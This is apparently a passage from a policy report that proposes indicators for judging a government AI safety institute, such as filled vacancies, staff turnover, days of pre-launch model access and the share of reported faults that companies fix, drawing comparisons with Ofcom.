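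| Vacancies filled | Filled posts as a share of funded posts, with technical posts counted separately | Models tested |
| Average stay | Years that technical staff remain | Models tested |
| Findings acted on | Serious faults fixed and retested before launch, as a share of those reported | Action by companies |
| Reports published | Share of evaluations with a public summary, and the delay | Whether outsiders can check the other figures |

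Days of access can vary between testers of the same model. AISI began its cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra seven days before the launch, while SecureBio received the model 22 days before. The number of days should be reported with a description of what the testers received, because three weeks with a heavily restricted version could reveal less than four days with the safeguards off.

Vacancies are the earliest warning sign. In March 2023 Ofcom had 346 online safety staff and a budget for 394, so it had filled about 88% of its posts. An institute that has filled only 60% has little reason to ask for a larger budget until it knows why people turn down its offers.

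Average stay takes longer to measure, but annual turnover is a reasonable substitute. Turnover across Ofcom was 7.6% in 2025-26, which would mean an average stay of about 13 years if it continued. An AI institute will not come close to that while companies pay so much more. Cutting turnover from 50% to 33% a year would still be a large improvement, because people would stay for an average of three years instead of two.

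The share of findings that companies act on is the most important measure and the easiest to manipulate. An institute could raise it by reporting trivial faults that companies are happy to fix. To prevent this, testers should rate each fault's severity before they send it to the company, and someone other than the original tester should check the repair. Agreements could also set deadlines, as X's commitments to Ofcom do. A rule such as "fix or explain within 14 days" would be easy to check in a quarterly report.

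The number of published reports has a similar weakness, because an institute could raise it by running many short tests. The share of completed evaluations with a public summary is harder to inflate, and it would have fallen sharply at CAISSI in June 2026.

Indicators of harm need more care. Visits to pornography sites from Britain fell by a third after the age checks began in July 2025, but Ofcom was still assessing how much of the fall came from children. An AI institute would have the same difficulty interpreting a fall in reported incidents, which could mean that models had become safer or that companies were reporting fewer incidents.

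The indicators are most useful when read together. If the institute fills its vacancies but days of access do not change, the next million pounds should probably go on negotiating access or drafting a law. If access improves but the tested share falls, the institute needs more testers. Recruits take time to arrive and learn, so a government should check vacancies after one year, the tested share after two, and findings acted on after three.
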